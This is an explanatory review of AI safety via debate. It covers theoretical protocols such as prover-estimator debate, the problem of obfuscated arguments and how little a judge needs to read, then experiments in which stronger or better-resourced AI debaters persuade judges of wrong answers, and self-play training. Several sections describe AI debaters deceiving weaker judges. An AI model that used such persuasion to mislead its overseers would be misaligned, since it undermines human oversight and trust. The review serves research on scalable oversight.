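People who rent computing power from servers they do not trust face a similar problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) on refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same program to two or more servers and assumes that at least one is honest. If their answers differ, the servers can narrow the disagreement to a single step by repeated halving, as with the receipts, and the client checks that step. The honest server needs to run the program only once, however powerful the others are.

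Some blockchain networks settle disputes in the same way. To save work, the network accepts a result computed elsewhere unless another party challenges it before a deadline. If someone does, the two parties repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation until one step remains, and the network runs that step itself. No human judgement is needed because a program specifies the computation exactly.

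A rich attacker may be able to start many disputes even if it cannot win any of them. The honest party runs the computation once but must reply in every dispute. If the computation has a trillion steps, each dispute takes about 40 rounds, so at a dollar per reply, 1,000 disputes would cost the honest party $40,000.

A deposit can reverse this. If every challenger must deposit $100 and a losing challenger's deposit goes to the winner, the honest party will collect $100,000 from the same 1,000 disputes. Like the fines for lying in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, a deposit that only the loser forfeits raises costs for the side that is wrong. But the honest party must first find the $40,000 and meet every deadline, so it can still lose for lack of money even if it would win every dispute it could afford to finish. AI debate avoids this problem as long as the designer, not the debaters, decides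 how many debates to hold.

### How little the judge needs to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure how many bits of the question and the debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They call this number debate query complexity.

Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of about a million logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more for the gate's output and two inputs, so 23 bits are enough to judge a calculation with a million steps. Doubling the size of the circuit would add only one bit.

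If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must read at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. The main theorem shows that reading some multiple of log *n* bits is enough for every problem that efficient debate can decide, and for no others. For these problems, letting the judge make random choices does not help.

The protocol saves the judge time but doesn't reduce the debaters' computing. In the circuit example, an honest debater only has to compute the values of a million gates. The general theorem, as in 2018, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the debate may be far longer than the part the judge reads. A protocol can therefore take very little of the judge's time and still require more computing than any real debater could do.

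### Letting the honest debater admit uncertainty

Prover-estimator debate tries to handle arguments that are too long to write out. Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be wrong, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice must then show that his estimates are mistaken.

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer. Bob, the estimator, gives his probability that the answer to the question is yes.
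2. Alice divides the question into a few subclaims that would settle it. Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, both separately and in combination.
3. Alice says whether Bob's previous estimate was too high, too low or about right. She gains if his new estimates imply a change in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it.
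5. At the end, a human judgement on the last subclaim replaces Bob's estimate. The stakes rise in every round.

Suppose Alice claims that a huge composite number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges that she says are empty. Bob knows that the number is composite but can't factor it. He says that exactly one of her ten statements is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. This is consistent with the number being composite, so Alice has no inconsistency to exploit. If she continues with one range, her statement about it is probably true, and Bob's 90% estimate that it is true is only 10 percentage points too low. If she divides that range into ten as well, his error in the next round will probably be about one point. Alice could do better only if she knew where the factor was.

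The protocol puts the burden of proof on the prover. If neither debater can find the flaw in the prover's argument, the prover's opponent, Bob, wins. He would have lost in the original form of debate.

An honest Alice can also win, however much computing power Bob has. If he starts with a false estimate, he must eventually contradict either himself or the final human judgement. Her gain from that contradiction outweighs her earlier losses because the stakes rise during the debate. But she must know the correct answer to every subclaim, and her argument must not be too sensitive to any of them.

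### The computing power that each role needs

The guarantee for an honest Bob is weaker. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes his effort as comparable to Alice's, but that does not mean equal. The bound on his computation is a multiple of the cost of running Alice's strategy once, and the multiple grows with

*q*·2<sup>3*q*</sup>·*n*·*d*<sup>2</sup>/*η*<sup>2</sup>

where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round, *n* is the length of the question, *d* is the number of rounds and *η* is how much extra reward Alice may gain from Bob's imperfect estimates.

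Increasing the number of subclaims from two to five raises this bound by a factor of 1,280. The bound also rises with the precision required. Suppose a debate has five rounds, an error in the subclaims can become four times as likely to affect the conclusion in each round, and a designer wants a guarantee of more than 95% correct answers. The factor 1/*η*<sup>2</sup> alone is then about 170 billion. The bound is an upper limit, and a trained estimator might need much less, but the theorem does not guarantee that two copies of a model with equal compute are enough.

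The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever Alice's strategy could distinguish them from the truth. Each correction uses the right answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find the strategy some other way. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, and it protects him on average over many questions but may still fail on individual ones.

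A designer knows before the debate which copy will be the estimator, so they can at least plan for the difference, for example by giving that copy more time to think.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

Prover-estimator debate requires an honest argument to be stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim has at most an *ε* probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* probability of changing, so a lower *ρ* means the conclusion is less sensitive to errors in the subclaims.

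A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a *ρ* of 100. If Bob falsely says that exactly one step is wrong and that he doesn't know which, he is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only one percentage point on each step, so Alice has little to gain by correcting him. Bob can therefore defeat a sound proof with the same tactic he would use honestly against an obfuscated argument.

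The protocol therefore arguably solves only half of the problem. A judge could always have avoided obfuscated arguments by rejecting every long and delicate argument. The difficulty was to do so without rejecting the honest ones, and an honest prover whose only argument is unstable still loses. The protocol's designers acknowledge this and consider it the safer error. They also argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements all being right. That is reasonable for conclusions drawn from a large body of evidence but not for mathematics, where they suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs of subclaims instead. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

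Li and colleagues, three of whom found and fixed that error, have since proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If her argument is too delicate, Bob points this out and she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with more important ones more likely to be picked. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, until a person judges the last one.

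Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published studies support a treatment. Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim, if her conclusion is false, depends on how large a majority she claims:

| Alice's argument | Stability *ρ* | Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 studies support it | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 50 of the 99 studies support it | 50 | at least 2% |
| A proof with 99 steps, all necessary | 99 | at least 1% |

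If a debater claims that 66 studies support the treatment, the majority disappears only if at least 17 of those claims are false, so one random check has a good chance of finding a false one. If she claims only 50, a single false claim may be enough to erase the majority.

Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument well enough to choose the right weights. He does not have to know which subclaims are false, so Alice gains nothing from more computing power. In this protocol, each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question. The bound for prover-estimator debate is also useless for an argument like this one, because with 99 subclaims in one round the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> is about 10<sup>89</sup>.

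Bob may have to repeat the debate many times to expose a false answer, though one win is enough because an honest Alice never loses. If *ρ* is 4 and the debate goes through five levels, his chance of catching a false claim in one debate may be as low as 1 in 1,024. He would then need about 3,070 debates to have a 95% chance of catching it, and each may require a human judgement. That is still far less work than checking every endpoint, since splitting each claim into 99 subclaims over five levels produces 9.5 billion of them.

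Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking questions can do much better. In this example, a judge who wants to be right 95% of the time would need at least about 920 answers if every part of the argument is that delicate. Giving the honest debater more computing power cannot reduce this number.

### Doing without the second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate relies on two equally capable AI systems, one of which tells the truth. They replace debate with a single prover who answers a judge's questions, so the judge no longer needs a well-resourced opponent for the prover.

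The method works for robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements change. The judge questions the prover about the computation, then checks a sample of the judgements it used. The number of checks needed is inversely proportional to that share, so a computation that tolerates errors in 1% of its judgements needs five times as many checks as one that tolerates 5%. No such method can work for every computation, because when a result depends on every judgement being right, the judge has to check them all.

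The liar's resources can still matter when there is no opponent. Some of the proofs hold against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the most efficient ones hold only against a prover limited to polynomial time, so a liar with enough computing power might break them.

### A first attempt with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to hold prover-estimator debates about long passages of text. The prover and estimator began as copies of the same one-billion-parameter Llama model, and two larger AI models judged the final subclaims. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch.

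Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward remained mostly negative. The prover behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did not clearly improve either, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

A sample debate suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it could read the passage. If the prover cannot divide a claim sensibly, the estimator has nothing useful to assess, and the rewards depend mostly on chance.

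Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, not just a matter of scale, because training may not find a strategy that is optimal in theory. This gap is real, since the theorem does not cover how a model would learn Bob's strategy. But their experiment cannot show that larger models would fail too, and they acknowledge that small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts probably contributed to the failure. They also did not plant hidden flaws in any arguments, so they did not test whether an estimator can resist obfuscation, which is the protocol's purpose.

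## Experiments with AI debaters of unequal strength

Most experiments on AI debate use language models that were not trained to debate. The models follow instructions and argue in ordinary prose before a judge who reads the whole exchange. These debates lack the guarantees of the theoretical protocols, but a researcher can give one debater a better model or more compute and count how often the judge is wrong. Khan and colleagues did this in a December 2023 tournament, where some matches pitted copies of the same model against each other with different amounts of compute.

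### A tournament of twenty debaters

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. They varied compute in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the debater wrote up to 32 drafts of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo chose one after reading each draft beside a dummy reply from the opponent. In critique-and-refinement, another model wrote up to 16 criticisms of an argument, and the debater revised the argument to answer the most helpful one.

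The debates concerned 291 questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not see. Each debate lasted three rounds, and both sides wrote at the same time. In each match, both debaters took a turn arguing for each answer. The judge, also GPT-4-Turbo, read every debate twice with the answers in a different order, because it tended to favour answers in one position. Playing all 190 possible pairings would have cost too much, so the tournament paired debaters with similar records and ended after 40 matches.

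Each debater received an overall Elo rating and separate ratings for arguing the correct and incorrect answers. Debaters persuaded the judge more often when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The choice of model mattered more than the number of drafts or critiques.

Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on other questions, and found that the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Their main results also come from debates between equal copies. When GPT-4-Turbo debated itself, with both sides choosing from 16 drafts, AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 54% after a consultancy and 48% without any help. For human judges, the figures were 88%, 78% and 60%. None of these figures measures what happens when only one debater improves.

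### Elo ratings and the contest formula

Elo ratings express the contest formula in different units. Suppose the true side has a rating of *E*<sub>T</sub>, the false side has a rating of *E*<sub>F</sub>, and arguing for the truth is worth *B* points. The odds in favour of the true side are then

10<sup>(*B* + *E*<sub>T</sub> − *E*<sub>F</sub>)/400</sup>

In the contest formula, the odds are *t* × (*x*/*y*)<sup>*r*</sup>. The truth advantage *t* is therefore 10<sup>*B*/400</sup>, and a tenfold increase in a debater's resources raises its rating by 400*r* points. Doubling its resources adds about 120 points if the decisiveness *r* is 1, and about 60 if *r* is 0.5.

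If truth is worth 100 rating points, the true side wins 64% of debates between equally rated debaters. A liar rated 100 points higher wins half the time, and one rated 300 points higher wins 76% of the time. The equivalent of the break-even resource ratio is therefore a break-even lead, the rating advantage at which the liar wins half the time, and it equals what truth is worth in points. An accuracy of 76% between equal copies, as in the main result for AI judges, means that truth was worth about 200 points.

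In the formula, the advantage of arguing for the truth is fixed, but Khan and colleagues found that it grew with the debater's skill. Suppose a weak debater has a rating of 20 when it argues for the truth and −20 when it lies, and a strong one has ratings of 260 and 140.

| Debaters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two weak debaters | 56% |
| Two strong debaters | 67% |
| Strong debater is right, weak one is wrong | 83% |
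| Weak debater is right, strong one is wrong | 33% |

Replacing both weak debaters with strong ones raises the judge's accuracy by 11 percentage points. Replacing only one, chosen at random, raises average accuracy by 2 points, to 58%, but the judge usually sides with the strong debater even when it is lying. Arguing for the truth is a bigger advantage for stronger debaters, but a weak honest debater still usually loses to a strong one, because stronger debaters are also rated higher when they lie.

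### When the stronger debater argued for the wrong answer

The published win rates are averages over both assignments of the answers, so they only set an upper limit on the judge's accuracy when the stronger debater was lying. In one match, a copy of GPT-3.5 that chose from 16 drafts won 77.4% of its debates against a copy that wrote only one. Even if it won every debate in which it was right, it must have won 54.8% of those in which it was wrong, so the judge was right at most 45.2% of the time when the copy with 16 drafts was lying.

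The same calculation works for two unequal matches between different models. The last column gives an estimate of the actual accuracy, assuming a truth advantage of 3, which is close to the figure for equal copies of GPT-4-Turbo.

| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger debater's win rate | Highest possible accuracy when it lied | Estimated accuracy when it lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 16 drafts | GPT-3.5, 1 draft | 77% | 45% | 39% |
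| GPT-4-Turbo, 32 drafts | GPT-3.5, 8 drafts | 82% | 36% | 31% |
| Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | GPT-3.5, 1 draft | 87% | 27% | 24% |

In all three matches, the judge would have done worse than chance when the stronger debater had the wrong answer. These estimates are probably too high, because weaker debaters gained less from being right. Under the same assumption, the judge would have been right 93% to 97% of the time when the stronger debater had the correct answer. Average accuracy would be between 60% and 66%, compared with 75% for equally strong debaters.

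### What extra drafts are worth

Matches between copies of one model come closest to isolating the effect of compute. If we measure a debater's resources by its number of drafts, the odds that the copy with more drafts wins should equal the ratio of drafts raised to the power *r*, so each match gives an estimate of *r*, the decisiveness.

| Model | Drafts | Win rate with more drafts | Implied decisiveness |
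|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 against 1 | 77% | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 against 1 | 62% | 0.36 |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 against 1 | 60% | 0.29 |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 4 | 56% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 4 | 53% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 8 | 51% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 16 | 49.5% | −0.03 |

With 291 questions argued both ways, the win rates have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the last three rows are hard to distinguish from no effect. Averaging over the two assignments also makes decisiveness look slightly lower than it was. With a truth advantage of 3, the first figure would be 0.56.

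At that value, the break-even ratio for GPT-3.5 is about 7, so a liar with more than seven times as many drafts as its opponent would usually win. The same calculation for GPT-4-Turbo, using its match of 16 drafts against 4, gives a break-even ratio in the thousands. The contest formula is unreliable that far from the data, but the difference between the two models is large. A model that already argues well in one attempt gains less from choosing among many drafts.

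Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo's skill levelled off beyond 16 drafts. They used a setting for 32 drafts that made the model's wording more random, and they suspect this may have made the arguments too varied. They also used a less random setting for single drafts than for several, so comparisons with a single draft do not perfectly isolate the effect of the number of drafts.

Extra drafts could make up for a small difference between models but not a large one. Using four drafts and eight critiques, Claude 2.1 beat a single-draft GPT-4-Turbo in 55% of debates. GPT-3.5 lost 58% of its debates against a single-draft Claude 2.1, even when choosing from 16 drafts.

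How a debater used its compute also mattered. By the researchers' count, four drafts combined with eight critiques used as many calls to the model as 16 drafts. Yet GPT-4-Turbo lost 57% of its debates with this combination against a copy that chose from eight drafts, despite making twice as many calls. Similarly, among Daughety and Reinganum's litigants, the party that spent more on experts could be the one with the weaker evidence.

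The value of extra drafts also depends on which model picks among them. In the tournament, the same model picked the drafts and judged the debates. When Khan and colleagues used a different version of GPT-4 to pick them, the judge's accuracy in debates between equals rose less with the number of drafts. Kenton and colleagues had the debating model choose among its own drafts, and found that choosing from four drafts instead of writing one made no substantial difference to accuracy. Best-of-N therefore helps a debater more when it can test its drafts on a copy of the judge. If only one side can do this, counting drafts will understate the inequality between the debaters.

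### Whether extra skill favours the truth

The finding that skill helps truth-tellers more than liars comes from debates about stories hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested it on a wider range of subjects with five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5 and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose from four drafts. The debaters wrote only opening arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings spread evenly over nine sets of questions.

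All five debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. It may have grown slightly on questions about a text that only the debaters could read, like those in the tournament, while questions where the judge saw everything showed no clear trend. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding may not generalise well. Their ratings use a slightly different scale, in which a lead of 500 points means odds of ten to one, so each point is worth a fifth less than in the tournament.

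Unequal debaters are a greater risk if the value of truth stays constant, because average accuracy then always falls when one randomly chosen side gets stronger, as in the original contest formula. Khan and colleagues' result would reduce this loss, and in the illustration it turned the loss into a small gain. With only one round, however, debaters could not answer each other, and a skilled truth-teller may need later rounds to expose a lie.

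Consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, gives a further reason for caution. Khan and colleagues found that when consultants chose from more drafts, those arguing for the wrong answer improved more than those arguing for the right one, and judges became less accurate. They suggest that developers had trained these models to be helpful and honest, so the models already argued well for correct answers and had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. Consistent with this, drafts for the wrong answer varied more in persuasiveness, so discarding the worst of them made a bigger difference.

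Extra drafts thus favored the true answer when the opponent was equally strong and the false one when there was no opponent. Debate becomes more like consultancy as the opponent grows weaker, so at some point extra compute presumably starts to favor the false answer. The averaged win rates do not show where that point is.

### Longer arguments and neutral opponents

A debater can also gain an advantage by writing more. Khan and colleagues ran a smaller tournament in which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. The AI judge rated longer arguments higher, even when they were worse. The main tournament therefore accepted only arguments of 70 to 150 words. Such a limit restricts how much the judge reads, but not the drafts, critiques and private reasoning behind it.

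A shared word limit may affect accuracy, even though the contest formula implies that raising it for both debaters changes nothing. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested limits from 30 to 300 words, always the same for both sides. It used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. Each side wrote once, and the same model argued both sides and judged.

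Agarwal and Khanna's main measure is the share of the judge's total confidence that goes to wrong verdicts. Suppose a judge is wrong in three cases out of ten, with a confidence of 0.9 when wrong and 0.6 when right. This share is then 39%, higher than the error rate of 30%. For most models, the share was lowest when arguments were 90 to 120 words long. With longer arguments, it rose again for some models, especially Mistral 7B, but stayed fairly low for Phi-4. The researchers suggest that very short arguments contain too little detail to reveal the truth, while very long ones leave more room for rhetoric.

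In Agarwal and Khanna's experiment, the two sides had equal length and compute but different instructions. The false side had to make a forceful, emotional case without admitting any doubt, while the true side had to explain the correct answer neutrally, without trying to persuade. This resembles the mixed pairs in Lind, Thibaut and Walker's experiment, where a partisan faced a neutral opponent. Agarwal and Khanna show that a small model can persuade a copy of itself to accept a false answer under these conditions, often with high confidence. They did not include debates in which both sides tried to persuade, so we cannot tell from their results how many of the errors came from the mismatch.

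### Quotations that the liar cannot invent

The hidden-story debates had a safeguard that many disputes lack. Debaters could quote the story, and a simple program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a debater defending the wrong answer could have made up a story that supported it, and the judge could not have known.

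In Khan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with quotations and arguments together, and lowest with arguments alone. Liars evidently gained more from free argument than truth-tellers did. Verified quotations limit the advantage of extra resources, since a better-resourced liar can search the story more thoroughly for misleading passages but cannot add to them. The evenly spread expert estimates in Kobayashi and Froeb's comparison were similarly limited, so the better-resourced side had only a small advantage once the other side had searched enough.

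A debater with fewer resources still has to find the right passage to quote. Stronger debaters used longer and more accurate quotations, while weaker ones more often quoted passages that were not in the story. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer chose quotations poorly. These debates were between equally strong debaters, so a debater with the correct answer but fewer resources than its opponent would presumably make this mistake more often.

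### What happens when the opponent disappears

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared equal debaters with a lone consultant before human judges. GPT-4o argued about factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptics. Each judge gave an answer before hearing any argument and again afterwards.

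Splitting the consultancies by whether the consultant was right gives accuracy at both extremes of the resource ratio, with debate between them.

| What the judge heard | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant who was right | 62% | 84% |
| Two equal debaters | 63% | 70% |
| A consultant who was wrong | 61% | 37% |

A consultant arguing for the wrong answer sometimes lost even with no opponent, although the contest formula predicts that it would always win. Judges relied partly on what they already believed. About half of those who started with the correct answer kept it after hearing only the case against it.

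A truthful consultant multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by 3.2, and a lying one divided them by 2.6. If these two effects simply combined, debate would multiply the odds by 1.2; it actually multiplied them by 1.4. This rough calculation suggests that the benefit of debate is what remains after two much larger effects nearly cancel out. If the debater arguing for the truth had been moderately less persuasive than GPT-4o, that benefit could have disappeared.

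The comparison has weaknesses because the debates came after the consultancies, and Rahman and colleagues invited back 51 of the judges, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully. But judges in both conditions were similarly accurate before hearing any arguments, so the debate judges did not start with much more knowledge.

Rahman and colleagues also made the contest more equal than it would have been outside the laboratory by giving the model sources to cite for both sides. Accurate sources were plentiful, but finding misleading ones often took targeted searches of unreliable websites. The researchers did these searches in advance, though a dishonest debater would normally have to do them itself.

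In one version of the study, AI judges imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs. Their accuracy after a debate was 78.5% when the debaters knew these details and 77.3% when they did not, so this knowledge did little harm to accuracy when both debaters had it. If only one debater knew the judge's beliefs, that debater might gain much more from them.

### Declining to decide

In Khan and colleagues' debates between equals, people who gave a verdict only when they were at least 75% confident answered 65% of the questions and were right 94% of the time. Human judges tended to be underconfident, while AI judges tended to be overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% sure of one answer and then just as sure of the other when the answers swapped positions.

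Low confidence is a useful warning only if judges feel less sure when they are more likely to be wrong. With a weak opponent, judges may feel sure even when they are wrong, because an argument that nobody answers well can seem conclusive. Rahman and colleagues measured how well confidence matched accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always stating a probability of 50% would score 0.25. The judges scored 0.23 after debates and 0.34 after consultancies, in which nobody answered the consultant.

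Asking the judge to decide several times has the same weakness. It removes random mistakes, but it cannot supply a reply that the weaker side failed to make. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate between equals several times and took the majority verdict, its error rate fell by 19%, but majority voting slightly reduced accuracy in consultancy.

### The judge's own ability

The effect of a gap between the debaters also depends on the gap between them and the judge. Khan and colleagues showed the tournament's debates to two other AI judges. The copy of GPT-3.5 with 16 drafts beat the copy with one draft in 77% of debates judged by GPT-4-Turbo, 73% judged by Claude 2.1 and 64% judged by GPT-3.5. The implied decisiveness is 0.44, 0.36 and 0.21, respectively.

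GPT-4-Turbo was also the most accurate judge of debates between equals. A judge who is better at telling good arguments from bad ones seems to respond more strongly to both truth and skill. Katz's model predicts this pattern, since more random judging lowers both decisiveness and the truth advantage. But GPT-4-Turbo had also picked the drafts, which explains part of the difference between the judges.

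In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge's knowledge of the subject, unlike its skill in judging, made the debaters' strength matter less. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the five debaters' ratings differed less than when only the debaters could read the text, and replacing one pair of equal debaters with a stronger pair changed accuracy less. A judge who can check an argument depends less on who makes it, so inequality should do most harm where the judge knows least and most needs a debate.

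Kenton and colleagues also tested whether weaker judges benefit from debate between equal debaters. When the text was hidden from the judge, debate made every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than answering unaided, although reading the text directly was better still. When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and lowered the accuracy of both Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as capable as the debaters. This agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helps a weak judge only above a certain level of capability. A larger gap between judge and debaters gives the judge more room to improve, but also makes it less able to use what the debaters provide.

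### Better advocates before AI judges of law

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examines how AI judges respond to advocates of different quality in legal disputes where experts disagree about the right answer. The study uses 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Several AI models wrote arguments for both sides. The AI judges then read a summary of the facts with arguments from a stronger advocate on one side and a weaker one on the other.

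If the facts and the law stay the same but a judge's decision changes when the advocates change, the advocates must have caused the difference. Suppose a judge finds for the appellant 60% of the time when the appellant has the better advocate and 40% of the time when the respondent does. The odds of a finding for the appellant then differ by a factor of 2.25. In the contest formula, such an experiment measures how strongly verdicts respond to advocacy, but it can't measure the truth advantage because a split appeal has no agreed answer.

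The experiment therefore cannot establish how persuadable a judge should be. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge who never changes their mind denies the parties a real hearing, and that one who always follows the more skilful advocate is not deciding the case. When the correct answer is known, researchers can use accuracy to distinguish good persuasion from bad. In a hard appeal, the best available test is whether the judge responds to legal content or to style, so Suttle and Lillis examine the two separately and compare the AI judges' reactions with expert ratings of the arguments.

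They also show that how persuadable an AI judge appears depends on whether it hears one advocate or two with opposing arguments. Tests in which a single speaker tries to change a model's mind therefore don't reliably predict how it will judge a debate. The researchers expected models to be harder to sway on American law than on Irish law, because American law features more in their training data. That would fit Kenton and colleagues' finding that debaters differed less when the judge could see everything.

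### Compute ratios that remain untested

When a model debated a copy of itself in these studies, the largest ratio of drafts was 16 to 1, in Khan and colleagues' GPT-3.5 match. The largest ratio was 4 to 1 for Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, and also in Kenton and colleagues' matches. One match reached a ratio of 18 to 1 in calls to the model. In that match, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 critiques won only 50.4% of the debates against a copy that wrote a single draft. None of these experiments tested ratios of 100 or 1,000 to 1. Matches between different models may involve larger differences in training compute, but the models also differ in design and data, so their results cannot be attributed to a particular ratio.

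These experiments varied only some uses of compute. None gave one copy of a model more time to reason privately than the other, or trained one copy for longer. Best-of-N sampling can only choose among arguments a model can write in a single attempt, so its plateau at 16 drafts is weak evidence about other uses. A debater with more time to study a story might find a decisive quotation that no number of hasty drafts would include. The extra time could help an honest debater more than a liar, since poor quotations caused most of the errors in debates between equals, but a liar could use it to look for misleading passages.

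The most useful missing figure is how often the judge was right when the stronger debater argued for the wrong answer, at each ratio Khan and colleagues tried. Researchers could calculate it from the existing transcripts, because the debaters argued both answers in every match.

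## How training sets AI debaters' resources and rewards, and how this differs from a courtroom

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. In training, the designer sets each debater's resources and its reward for winning, and so has more control over the debaters than any court has over the advocates who appear before it.

### Self-play step by step

Self-play puts one model in two roles. A training run repeats these steps many times:

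1. The designer picks a question. Nobody has to know the answer.
2. One copy of the model argues for an answer, and another copy argues against it. Each has its own instructions and may reason in private before it speaks.
3. A judge, often a weaker AI model that stays fixed, reads the debate and gives a verdict.
4. The verdict becomes the reward. In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the first debater, Alice, she earns 0.75 and her opponent, Bob, earns 0.25.
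5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that statements which earned more become more likely.

In some versions the designer assigns the sides, while in others one copy chooses an answer and the other criticises it. Developers have already trained most models to be truthful, so a copy assigned the false answer may drift towards the true one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* therefore required debaters to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted their side.

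Because the two copies share their weights, each immediately gains whatever the other learns, whereas a law firm can keep a successful tactic to itself for years. Sharing weights also makes progress hard to see, because a steady win rate may mean that both roles have stopped improving or that they are improving equally fast. The DeepMind researchers therefore matched earlier versions of each role against later ones. Alice seemed to improve for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%.

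### What identical copies leave unequal

Two copies of a model with the same budget may still have unequal chances of winning, because one answer may be easier to defend. The judge may already lean towards it, or the evidence for it may be easier to explain.

A debater's own opinions can also affect how well it does. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models 300 questions about morality and matters of opinion, several times each and in different wordings. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the wording changed, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each other before a weaker AI judge, arguing both sides of every question. All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. But another model, comparing single arguments outside the debate, rated those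 that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant.

Two copies of one model presumably share its beliefs, so when they take opposite sides, one has to argue against what it believes. This helps the true side if the belief is true. Suppose believing an answer doubles a debater's odds of winning, and being right multiplies them by a further 1.5. The true side then wins 75% of the time when the model's belief is true, but only 43% when it is false. Debate would work worst on questions the model gets wrong, and giving both copies more compute would not necessarily change that. Carro and colleagues used questions without agreed answers, so they could not measure accuracy.

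Letting debaters choose their side does not fully solve the problem. When the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model's belief, models often chose to defend the judge's view instead of their own.

Speaking order is another source of inequality. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in almost every pairing of models. Having both debaters make their statements simultaneously avoids this, but that is impossible when one copy has to criticise what the other has written.

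### What swapped sides and equal compute can fix

Researchers often run each debate twice and have the debaters swap answers the second time, as in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. Averaging the two results shows which debater is more persuasive, even if one answer is easier to defend.

Having the debaters swap sides can also correct a verdict when they are unequal. Suppose a judge would favour answer X by 3 to 1 after a debate between equals, and one debater is strong enough to multiply the odds of whichever answer it defends by four. When the strong debater argues for X, the odds for X are 12 to 1. When it argues against X, they are 3 to 4. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives 3 to 1, the same as in a debate between equals.

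Swapping the debaters' sides works only if the stronger debater gains equally from its strength on both sides, which was not the case in Khan and colleagues' tournament. Swapping also cannot show whether the judge favours an answer because it is true or because it is easier to defend. If the debaters are identical copies, swapping achieves even less, because the second debate is just another run of the first.

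Giving both debaters the same compute removes differences in how many drafts they can write or how long they can reason privately, but it does not ensure that each has enough. A critic who must find one flaw in a long solution may need far more compute than the debater who wrote it, so with equal amounts the critic may run out first.

### What trained debaters have learned

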